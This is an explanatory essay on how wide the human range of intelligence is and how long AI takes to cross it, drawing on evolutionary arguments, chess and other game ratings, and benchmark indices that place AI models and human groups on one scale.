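Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, disputes that similar designs imply easy engineering. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same. Some can do a few hundred miles an hour, and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which is still slower than all of them. Because the cars in the yard are so similar, the owner expects that once the home-made car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be going very fast.

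This is a mistake because the slow cars are rocket cars with something broken, such as a fuel tank. Nearly all the design work is done, so an afternoon of repairs will make one fast. The home-made car has no rocket, and adding one might take two centuries. Similarly, a person with a severe cognitive impairment may have nearly everything a genius has, whereas a program that performs equally badly may have almost none of it.

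Her other example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed the intelligence of a dead human long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass that of living humans. If a tiny physical difference can separate no intelligence from ordinary intelligence, then a tiny difference between the village idiot and Einstein doesn't show that an engineer could easily get from one level to the other.

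Grace's examples remove a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, without showing that the crossing will be slow. An AI company could have a mediocre system that differs from a brilliant one only by a single fault, and repairing that fault would take the system across the human range very quickly. We can't tell from the similarity of human brains whether AI developers are in that position.

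### Why harmful mutations keep people different

Grace also argues that people would differ in intelligence however hard it was to design a brain, because of what geneticists call mutation-selection balance. Parents pass on their genes with occasional copying errors, some of them harmful. Natural selection removes harmful versions of genes, because people who carry them have fewer surviving children on average, but it works slowly, and new errors keep arising.

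Let $u$ be the chance that a working copy of a gene turns into a harmful one when a parent passes it on. Let $s$ be the fraction by which each harmful copy reduces the number of children its carrier can expect to have. Finally, let $q$ be the fraction of all copies in the population that are harmful. If $q$ is small, then in each generation mutation adds about $u$ to it, and selection removes about $sq$. While harmful copies are very rare, selection has little to remove, so their number grows. As it grows, selection removes more of them, until the gains and losses are equal:

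$$u = sq, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{u}{s}$$

Suppose the mutation rate is one in 100,000 and each harmful copy of a gene reduces its carrier's expected number of children by 1 percent. Then one copy in a thousand is harmful. If 5,000 genes affect how well the brain works, and everybody has two copies of each, the average person has ten harmful copies. The number varies by chance, so about 3 percent of people will have four or fewer and about 5 percent will have sixteen or more, though they all have the same brain design.

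Stronger selection would not get rid of the problem. If each harmful copy reduced its carrier's expected number of children by 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the average person would have one harmful copy instead of ten, so the average loss would be the same.

The formula contains only the mutation rate and the strength of selection, not how long evolution took to find the design or how hard it would be for an engineer to improve. A brain that was easy to design could therefore produce the same spread of abilities as one that was nearly impossible to design. If so, we can infer almost nothing from the spread about how quickly AI will cross it.

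Grace allows one exception. The spread would be informative if the harm done by a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent person. That might be true if, for example, brains that lose a lot from a small fault also gain a lot from a small improvement. But machines don't usually work that way. AI Impacts notes that breaking a random piece of a machine can often make it worse, but this doesn't mean that adding one can make it better.

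Upbringing, schooling and harmless genetic differences presumably matter too, and the argument doesn't require mutations to explain everything. If mutations alone could plausibly make people differ a lot, we should have expected large differences anyway, so we learn little from seeing them. Alexander still thinks this leaves too much unexplained, because mutations may explain why Einstein and an average person differ, but not why that difference should be anything like as large as the one between an average person and a mouse. This is a fair objection if we want to know why AI has crossed the human range slowly, but it doesn't support the argument for a fast crossing, which depends on similar brains being evidence of similar intelligence.

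### From effort to time

The last premise, that less engineering means less time, depends on how much engineering gets done in a year, which can change a great deal. AI Impacts notes that if AI systems start to improve themselves, they might cross the human range much faster than past systems did. AI could then cross even a wide range quickly.

Alexander describes another way for this to happen. The hydrogen bomb was very hard to invent, but physicists could then make a much bigger one by adding more hydrogen. Evolution produced human intelligence from something like a chimpanzee's in a short time, which suggests to him that intelligence may also be easy to scale up after a certain point. He admitted that AI hadn't behaved like this, since each better chess program took a lot of work. Language models fit his comparison better, because developers have improved them partly by using more computing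 power. But on the usual measures, each equal gain has required multiplying the computing power, so getting from the village idiot to Einstein this way could still be expensive and slow.

### How far apart people are

Scientists' output is a popular example in attempts to measure the human range directly. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) found that some researchers publish at least fifty times as fast as others. Zener (1968) describes a typical case in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, while a very small group wrote a large part of the papers.

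Small differences in ability can produce very large differences in output, so these figures don't mean that the best scientists are fifty times as intelligent. Shockley inferred from the shape of the distribution that a scientist's output is the product of several largely independent factors, which might include finding a good problem, solving it and writing up the result. If one scientist is twice as good as another on each of six such factors, the first will publish 64 times as much, because $2^6 = 64$.

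This fits what the psychologist David Wechsler found in the 1930s, when he compared the best person in a thousand with the worst on many physical and mental abilities. On abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed, the best was often only two or three times as good as the worst. The range is narrow for separate abilities but wide for what people achieve with them.

Other measures of achievement make the range look even wider. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) points out that citation counts might be extremely unequal even if scientific ability isn't, because a small lead becomes a huge one if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations.

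AI Impacts also mentions the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. In one year, a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100. The problems were too hard to tell most of the entrants apart, so these scores don't mean that the winner was infinitely better. The fact that most people could never have discovered general relativity doesn't show that the human range is wide either. We choose that example because only the very best could do it, and this would be true however narrow the range was.

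Runners are a better example for Grace's purpose. According to AI Impacts, the fastest are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, although their bodies have nearly the same design. This supports the view that similar designs can perform very differently, but it is weak evidence about how wide the range of intelligence is. AI Impacts is unsure how much of the spread on mental tasks comes from general ability and how much from training or non-cognitive skills.

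### Learning ability and competence

Matthew Barnett argues in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* that people in this debate confuse learning ability, which is how fast someone acquires a skill, with competence, which is how well they perform it now. We use the word "intelligent" both for a child who learns quickly and for an expert who performs well. Magnus Carlsen could play blindfolded and would still beat Barnett at chess, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five, and Barnett has hardly played. To see how much more talented Carlsen is, we would have to compare him with people who have practised as much as he has.

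Barnett thinks people differ much less in learning ability than in competence, and he offers two versions of this claim. In one, people with the same background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at about the same rate. In the other, most people could learn nearly everything the best people can, if they really tried. A mouse, by contrast, could never learn chess. Barnett quotes the educator Sal Khan, who says that about 15 percent of people in Western Europe could read four centuries ago. An educated person at the time might have guessed that good schools could raise this to 20 or 30 percent, but the true figure turned out to be close to 100.

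Reading is good evidence that people underestimate what others can learn, but not that everyone learns at the same rate, since some children take much longer to learn it than others. Barnett accepts that some people may never learn calculus however hard they try, and gives the same explanation as Grace. He imagines a hundred identical machines, each with a different random part broken. Some stop completely, some slow down, and some work as before because the part didn't matter. He expects people with no broken parts to learn about equally well. It is hard to see how anyone could test this, because he counts even a habit of procrastinating as a broken part and admits that everyone has some broken parts.

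Psychologists have tested learning ability more directly by giving the same task to people and other animals. In the oddity problem, the subject sees several objects and earns a reward for choosing the odd one out. In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best group of humans 138.

How wide the human range looks in these results depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. The children needed 550 fewer trials than the chimpanzees, and the best humans needed 622 fewer than the children, so the two gaps are about the same size. In ratios, the children learned 1.7 times as fast as the chimpanzees, and the best humans 5.5 times as fast as the children, so the gap among humans is much larger. Neither calculation compares a village idiot with an Einstein, because the slowest humans were small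 children.

The number of trials also depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the task. *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983) describes an earlier experiment in which the objects other than the odd one were similar but not identical. Apes learned this version in 530 to 640 trials, fewer than the children needed in the other experiment.

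Thomas and Frost add that many such experiments don't show what the animal has learned. If the same three objects keep appearing, the animal can memorise which one brings a reward without grasping the idea of an odd one out. The experimenter has to use new objects on every trial to rule this out. Differences in eyesight matter too. Noble and Thomas (1985) found that people and squirrel monkeys find different versions of the problem hardest, and discuss whether this is because the monkeys see colours differently. So these experiments are weak evidence about the human range, though they count against the idea that all people learn at nearly the same speed.

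The distinction between learning and competence matters more for AI than for people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, needed about a hundred million games to reach his level, according to Barnett, while Lee had played about 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo was above the human range in competence but far below it in learning ability. If the similarity of human brains makes the human range narrow in either respect, it is more likely to be in learning ability. But the evidence that AI crosses the range slowly, such as the decades chess programs took to get from beginner to champion, is about competence. People could therefore differ little in learning ability even if AI takes a long time to cross the human range of competence.

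### Other explanations for a slow crossing

Alexander changed his mind about how quickly AI would cross the human range when he saw AI Impacts' evidence from chess and other games, and he looked for reasons why the range could be so wide. One possibility is that the brain is built for other purposes and has to play chess in a roundabout way. He imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one inside the game, and it works at a tiny fraction of the computer's real speed. Perhaps bad chess players are in her position, and good ones have found a way to use more of their brain's computing power.

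If this is right, people should differ much less at things the brain evolved to do, such as recognising objects and moving around them. Driving depends on these abilities, yet in 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. Although this was only one example, it made him doubt the explanation.

Another possibility is that AI doesn't really spend long at human level. It may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, and its average happens to fall within the human range. Alexander was sure that this happens, but was surprised that the average would land there so often. One of his readers had a good answer, which is that we only hold contests between people and computers when both have a chance of winning. We don't hold them for tasks like compiling spreadsheets, where computers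 would easily win.

Alexander's last suggestion is that Hofstadter was right, and Einstein does belong far to the right of the village idiot. People may be so far beyond other animals that someone could be much less intelligent than Einstein and still much more intelligent than a chimpanzee. He compares this with size, where most of the variation among animals is among whales, and two kinds of blue whale differ by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. He finds it shocking that intelligence might be like this, but has no evidence against it.

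### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025, an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the drawing's tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He also said that he had won a clear bet on the question, apparently the one about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He added that the disputed distance was about five years, less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history. He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

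This confused some readers, because they had always taken the drawing to be about how much room there is above Einstein, and the progress of language models has no bearing on that. Yudkowsky explained that he had been talking about time. He conceded that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", but not about the room above Einstein.

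The size of the error depends on what he had expected. A former colleague had understood him to mean that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. By that standard, the error is large. But AI has also moved through the human range quickly compared with the rest of its history. If AI was at the village idiot's level in 2024, by 2026 it still couldn't reliably count coffee mugs but had passed most professional mathematicians on research-level problems.

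Several people have defended the drawing by blaming the slow crossing on how developers train language models. The internet contains a huge amount of writing by ordinary people, so a model that learns to predict it soon resembles an ordinary person. Writing by people like Einstein is scarce, so developers have had to find other ways to improve their models. On this view, progress slowed because good examples ran short, not because Einstein is far from the village idiot. Another defence is that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. They need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, so their learning ability may not have reached the village idiot's level yet.

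One objection is that there is little sign of the slowdown this defence is supposed to explain. The length of task that AI can complete has grown steadily, and if anything faster since developers began to rely less on predicting human text. Another objection is that the defence doesn't explain why older chess programs, which didn't learn from human text at all, took decades to cross the human range. Its supporters can point to AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess only by playing against itself and went from random moves to far above any human within hours. But programmers had worked on computer chess for more than half a century before AlphaZero, so its crossing was fast only if we start counting when it began to train.

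## How long AI takes to cross the human range

AI's crossing time on a measure is how long it takes to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. In board games this has mostly taken decades. On science and mathematics exams, language models seem to have gone from the level of an average person to that of an expert in under three years. Both times depend on which people are chosen to mark the bottom and top of the range, and a different choice can change the result by decades.

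### Elo ratings and computer chess

Chess has the best record of a crossing, because people and programs have ratings on the same scale. The scale bears the name of its inventor, Arpad Elo, who designed it so that the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. If player A's rating is $R_A$ and player B's is $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

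$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings can each expect half a point. A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After a game, a player's rating changes by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score and $K$ is a constant, often 20. If $K$ is 20, a player rated 1,500 gains 15 points for beating a player rated 1,700, but loses only 5 for losing. Ratings therefore drift towards values at which expected scores match actual scores on average.

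Unlike a simple ranking, this scale gives the gap between two ratings a definite meaning in terms of results. But a gap of 100 points doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of understanding or of work by programmers.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at an Elo rating of about 800 and the top of the human range at 2,882, Magnus Carlsen's highest rating. Under the Elo formula, a beginner who played Carlsen could expect to score about one point in 160,000 games. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a machine played at about 800 in 1957, the year of the first complete chess program, but he gave no source for the figure. AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902, rather than to Deep Blue's win against Garry Kasparov in 1997, because one match doesn't show which player is stronger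 overall. That makes the crossing time about 49 years.

The time chess programs took to cross the human range depends heavily on the starting point used. An average club player has a rating of about 1,500, and according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), a program had reached that level by the mid-1960s. Going from an average player to the best in the world therefore took about 40 years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a Swedish list of chess computers that begins in 1984, when the leader was rated 1,631, and a program on that list had passed the best humans by 2005. The list covers machines that ordinary players could buy, and research machines such as Belle had already reached master level by 1984, so the list alone would misleadingly suggest that the same crossing took 21 years.

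We could measure the range in computing power instead of years. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) tracks chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and reports an average gain of 37.6 points a year, or 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, going from a beginner to Carlsen takes about 400 million times as much computing power. This figure is hard to interpret because programmers were also improving the software. With the software held fixed, the range looks much smaller. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, the modern program Stockfish needed to examine fewer than 1,000 positions a move to beat a good club player, and fewer than 100,000 to beat a program about as strong as the best humans. Deep Blue had examined at least 200 million. So Stockfish needs roughly a hundred times as much computing power to go from club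 player to world champion, and even the larger search takes a modern computer a fraction of a second.

### Other games, and pictures

AI Impacts estimated crossing times for several other tasks:

| Task | AI reached beginner level | AI reached the top level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956, and before 1961 | 1994 | over 33 years, perhaps 38 |
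| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level only) | about 20 years |
| Naming objects in ImageNet pictures | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The date when AI finished crossing the human range in Go is fairly certain. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, didn't treat this as proof that AlphaGo was the better player. But in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 363 points, so the October version would have been stronger than Ke Jie if the May version could win more than 11 percent of its games against him, which hardly anyone would doubt after that match. The starting date is much less certain, because it comes from informed guesses by people such as David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program and warned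 that early programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings.

The evidence for draughts is worse. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers that Arthur Samuel's program played at beginner level in 1956 partly from a story that IBM's share price rose after the company showed the program to shareholders. It dates the end of the crossing to a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Six draws suggest that the two were about equal, not that Chinook was better.

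StarCraft is a computer game in which players build armies and fight in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its starting date on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. Its end date is in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Many observers complained that AlphaStar had won by controlling its units faster and more accurately than any human could, and Korzekwa mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). If the contest is supposed to be about strategy, AI may not have finished crossing the human range in 2018.

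ImageNet stands out because AI took only three years to cross the human range. The task is to name the main object in a picture, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people, including some friends of the researchers, tried it without training and got between 74 and 89 percent right. The researchers took the median, 81 percent, as beginner level, and a program passed it in 2012. Using the best of the five scores instead would have made the crossing time even shorter. The top level was 94.9 percent, the score of the better of two trained annotators.

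The human range on ImageNet is much narrower than the one in chess. Carlsen is the best of many millions of players, most of whom have tried hard to improve, whereas hardly anyone practises naming ImageNet pictures. If there were a world championship in it, the best people would probably score higher and AI would probably have taken longer to cross the range. So the fact that AI took 3 years to cross the human range on ImageNet and 49 in chess doesn't show that it develops sixteen times as fast at vision as at chess.

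Slow crossings were common. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) reports that backgammon took about two decades, and that machine translation and driving seemed to be moving gradually through the human range. The quick crossings she knew of were mostly in easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. She inferred that general AI would probably take some time too. If a system combines many skills, and each crosses its own human range slowly and at a different time, its overall performance will also rise gradually. She noted, however, that board games are similar enough that they could all be exceptions.

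### What doubling a brain might be worth

Grace considered one way general AI could cross the human range faster than chess programs did. By her figures, a chess program gains only 30 to 60 Elo points when its hardware doubles. If human brains gain much more from doubling in size, an AI that worked like a brain might improve much faster as its hardware grew.

Grace roughly estimates that doubling brain size is worth 300 chess rating points. The standard deviation of brain size, or how much people typically differ from the average, is about 10 percent. Multiplying by 1.1 seven times roughly doubles a number, so a brain twice the size is about seven standard deviations larger. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so seven standard deviations of size should go with about two of intelligence. Grace took the figure of 300 points for that difference in intelligence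 from a book on chess talent, which doesn't justify it. She checked it by assuming that chess ratings span about 2,000 points, or seven standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 300 points. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess ratings, two standard deviations of intelligence might be worth one of chess, or about 300 points.

At 300 points per doubling, getting from beginner to Carlsen would take 7 doublings. At 30 to 60 points, it would take 35 to 69 doublings. If hardware doubled every two years and nothing else improved, that would take 14 years at the faster rate and at least 70 at the slower ones.

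Grace acknowledges that most of the steps are weak. People with larger brains may be slightly more intelligent for reasons other than size, such as better nutrition in childhood. Even if size is the cause, nobody has a brain seven standard deviations above average, so the estimate extends the pattern far beyond anyone who has taken a test. If "half of the variation" means half of the variance, as statisticians would normally read it, the estimate is about 400 points instead of 300.

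The figure for chess programs is also uncertain, because doubling a program's computing power helps less the more it already has. A program with very little can gain about 300 points from a doubling, the same as Grace's estimate for brains. After about ten doublings, the gain falls to about 30. So the tenfold difference between brains and programs may come largely from measuring programs at a stage when more computing power no longer helps much.

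### Putting people and language models on one scale

Language models are harder to track than chess programs because models from different years have taken different tests. A test that was hard for a model in 2020 is too easy to distinguish between current models, and the 2020 model would score zero on most current tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised a way to compare models that took different tests, and Epoch AI uses it for its Capabilities Index.

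In the index's formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The score rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as this difference grows, and is 50 percent when capability and difficulty are equal. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and steepness of the curves that best reproduce the models' actual scores, so nobody sets a benchmark's difficulty in advance. The original data contained 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

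Researchers can compare two models that took different tests if a third model took both. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy test, a new model scores 50 percent on a hard test, and a third model scores 88 percent on the easy test and 12 percent on the hard one. If both curves have a steepness of 2, the third model is one unit above the easy test and one unit below the hard test. The new model is therefore two units above the old one.

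General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people to the data as if they were models, using scores from earlier research. A trend line through the three best models at each date then shows when AI reached each group:

| Group | Who they are | Capability | Date AI crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
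| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | The very best people on a test | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The whole crossing would take just under five years, about a tenth as long as in chess and close to the five years Yudkowsky gave when he conceded that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein. The lab gives a 95 percent range of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last date, but this assumes that it has placed the top performers correctly, and that placement may well be wrong.

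That position is based on two scores of 90 percent. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got one on a set of hard school-competition problems, and the top player got the other on GeoBench, which tests how well people can work out where a photograph was taken. When the lab updated its data later in 2026, it moved the gold medallist to the group of domain experts. The skilled generalists' score of 40 percent on the same mathematics problems came from one computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics.

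The data on experts are better, but they still leave the date uncertain. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Specialists scored 81 percent on it in one study and 70 percent in another, so a model that scored 75 percent would outscore only the second group. Skilled people from other fields scored 22 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

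*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools as the AI. This would give a clearly better baseline for ordinary people than crowd workers' scores do, but it would leave the top of the human range as uncertain as before.

For language models too, the human range looks wider when measured in computing power than in years. Skilled generalists are just below Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on the lab's scale, and domain experts are level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models are about 0.87 units apart. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises when a developer adds computing power without changing the method. By their central estimate, a gain of 0.87 units requires about 180 times as much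 computing power for training, though estimates from the individual families range from 80 to 1,400 times. The trend line rose this much in 15 months because companies were both spending much more on computing and improving their methods. If either slowed down, later parts of the range could take much longer.

Some evidence of a fast crossing doesn't depend on the index. The Virology Capabilities Test compares models with expert virologists on practical problems in virus research. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, outscored 43 percent of the experts, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, outscored 94 percent. So on this test, AI went from slightly below the typical expert to near the top in about two years.

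### How average people came out ahead of experts

The lab based its dates on 30 of the 38 benchmarks. The eight it removed included the ARC-AGI visual puzzles and several tests of common sense. When it kept them in, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

This happened because the method infers a test's difficulty mostly from how well AI does on it. Suppose models do very badly on a puzzle test, so the method gives it a difficulty of 3. If average people score 95 percent and the curve has a steepness of 2, the method estimates their capability at about 4.5. Now suppose models do fairly well on a science exam, so it gets a difficulty of 2. Experts who score 70 percent on it get a capability of about 2.4. The experts would presumably have done very well on the puzzles too, but nobody had tested them on those.

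Missing data were part of the problem. The lab tested this by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100 percent on any test where average people had scored over 90 percent. Most expert groups then moved above average people, but average people still ranked too high. The lab suspects this is because average people had never taken the hardest exams, on which they would have scored very low.

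Even if no scores were missing, a single difficulty for each test couldn't fit both people and AI, because they differ in which tests they find harder. People who can solve a graduate chemistry problem can nearly always answer a simple question about where an object will fall, but many models have done better at the chemistry.

Removing the eight tests was a sensible way to get a consistent scale, but it also removed many of the tasks on which people did best. The claim that AI passed the average human in December 2022 is therefore about technical and scientific questions. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few days earlier, was as intelligent as a typical adult.

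### Four scales instead of one

At the end of August 2026, the lab published a new version with four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. It puts back the tests that are easy for people. The expected score of test-taker $i$ on benchmark $b$ is, in essence,

$$\text{score} = g_b + (1 - g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \lambda_{bk}\,\theta_{ik} - d_b\Big)$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the test-taker's level on ability $k$, and $\lambda_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark depends on that ability. $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $g_b$ is the expected score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. As before, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

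The lab didn't choose the four abilities in advance. It let the computer find them and then named each after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The results, as of late August 2026, were:

| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, research mathematics | Above every group | Already crossed |
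| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts | Experts in spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Below people, but with no recent models tested | None |

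This version was much better than a single scale at predicting scores the lab had held back, which is good evidence that one number leaves out something important. It also means there is no single date when AI passed the experts. AI has crossed the human range on scientific knowledge, where every model since 2023 ranks above all the groups of people. On puzzles, it was still somewhere in the middle of the range in August.

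On one test of chemistry knowledge, experts with a PhD in the subject scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent. The gap is less impressive than it sounds, because the model has learned from writing about every branch of chemistry and no chemist knows them all. The lab itself says that such tests measure breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

Missing data are an even bigger problem with four abilities than with one. In a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each benchmark, only 6 percent of the cells would contain a score. At first, repeated runs of the same calculation gave different sets of abilities, because several sets fitted the data equally well. The lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. It also assumed that each new model in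 a family, such as the GPT series, would probably be better than the one before.

With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but their estimates for people differed. Six runs gave the results in the table. The other four placed people much lower on agentic capabilities, which would mean AI will soon pass every group, and higher on fluid intelligence, which would mean AI is still below the average person. Both sets of estimates fit the scores about equally well.

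The reason is that the human data contain no domain expert's score on any of the three puzzle tests that best define fluid intelligence. The experts' lead on those tests comes largely from assuming that they are at least as good as generalists. Nobody had supplied a human score for any of the three benchmarks that best define agentic capabilities, either. Planning around the forecast dates would be unwise until someone gives these tests to people.

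### Measuring the questions instead of the test-takers

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid some of these problems by rating questions instead of inferring their difficulty from AI's scores. They give each question a level on 18 scales, which include logical reasoning, attention, and several kinds of knowledge. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 is what children learn in elementary school, level 3 is high school, and level 5 is graduate study. A classic question in psychology is where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might be level 4 on understanding other minds but level 0 on arithmetic.

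A language model rated how demanding 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks are on each scale, following written instructions for that scale. This collection is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". An AI's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers half of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues count only questions that are at least as demanding on that scale as on any other, to keep other kinds of difficulty from affecting the result.

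A model's result therefore doesn't change when someone tests another model. On Epoch's index it can, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together, and it warns that values may shift slightly as new results come in. A crossing date on such an index could therefore change years after the crossing.

The 15 models in the original study had different relative strengths. Larger models knew more. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds, even when they were small. A small reasoning model could therefore be ahead of a large ordinary one on some scales and behind it on others.

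ADeLe originally had no human test-takers. The Policy Lab added a comparison with 13- and 14-year-olds, using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test. The lab imagined a good pupil who correctly answers every question that at least a fifth of real pupils got right, and fails all the others. Real pupils miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right. Language models overtook the imagined pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of scales where the lab could make the comparison. At least one model has since passed level 5 on every group of scales. ADeLe has no questions above level 5, so it can't show how far beyond that level the best models are.

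A level on one scale may also be much rarer among people than the same level on another. Under ADeLe's original rule of thumb, each step up a scale meant that about a tenth as many people in the world could answer. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested this against results from school and reasoning tests. They found that each step divides the number of people by about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention, and 32 for volume (the amount of material in a question). On their figures, about one person in 130 can handle level 3 in knowledge, but only one in 33,000 can in volume. An AI at level 3 on both would look balanced on ADeLe but be far more exceptional by human standards in volume than in knowledge.

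These numbers are rough, because no one has given the tests to a sample of the whole world. Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how the world's population would do, given the results of a particular group. When they checked the approach on groups whose full results they knew, the estimates were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on a reasoning test, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS. The TIMSS estimates tracked the true results less closely than the smaller group's own scores did. On some scales, people appeared to find harder questions easier, probably because there were too few questions. The method may improve, but we can't yet use it to determine when AI passed a given share of humanity.

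### Why experts still have jobs

A reader of the lab's first study objected that its claims clearly couldn't be true, since average people, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The lab replied that it had never claimed AI could replace them. Real experts took these tests in limited time and scored lower than the best models, but their jobs also involve unclear instructions, other people, and projects that last months, which the tests leave out.

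The objection is right about the labels. "Domain expert" suggests someone who can do everything a chemist does, but on the index it mostly means someone who can answer difficult exam questions. AI companies also have reasons to work hardest on the skills that people test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes how developers may do well in popular domains such as coding while neglecting many other kinds of valuable work. A model could then score higher than experts on the index and still be little use in most of their jobs. Consistent with this, none of the six models that Epoch tried on its own staff's work in November 2026 met the standard for employees.

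People still having jobs is weak evidence that AI hasn't passed them at a particular skill. Employers take years to reorganise work around a new tool, and they may need a person who is legally responsible for a decision. Sometimes customers prefer a human. Chess programs overtook the best players in about 2006, but grandmasters still earn a living from chess because people would rather watch Magnus Carlsen than a stronger machine.

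## Why AI beats people at some tasks and fails at others

A language model can outscore every group of experts on scientific questions and still miscount the mugs in a picture. A person who could answer those questions would find counting the mugs trivial. People and language models acquire their abilities in very different ways, so a task that is easy for one can be hard for the other.

### How brains and language models get their abilities

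A human brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution and one lifetime of experience in a body. Evolution favoured animals that could spot predators, keep their balance and find their way home. Among our more recent ancestors, it also favoured those who could tell what others in their group were up to. Babies inherit brains that learn these skills quickly, and they practise for years by grabbing, dropping and throwing whatever they can reach. Evolution did little to favour skills such as multiplying three-digit numbers, because hardly anyone's survival ever depended on them.

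A language model starts as random numbers and, in the first stage of training, learns to predict the next word, using more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Following a proof helps it predict the last line, and knowing French helps it predict a French sentence, so the model acquires whatever skills make text more predictable. It therefore learns more about subjects people write about a lot, such as law, chemistry and programming, than about things they rarely write down. For example, hardly anyone describes which mugs on a table are steaming, because everyone at the table can see them. Developers now train models on pictures too, but captions usually leave out such details.

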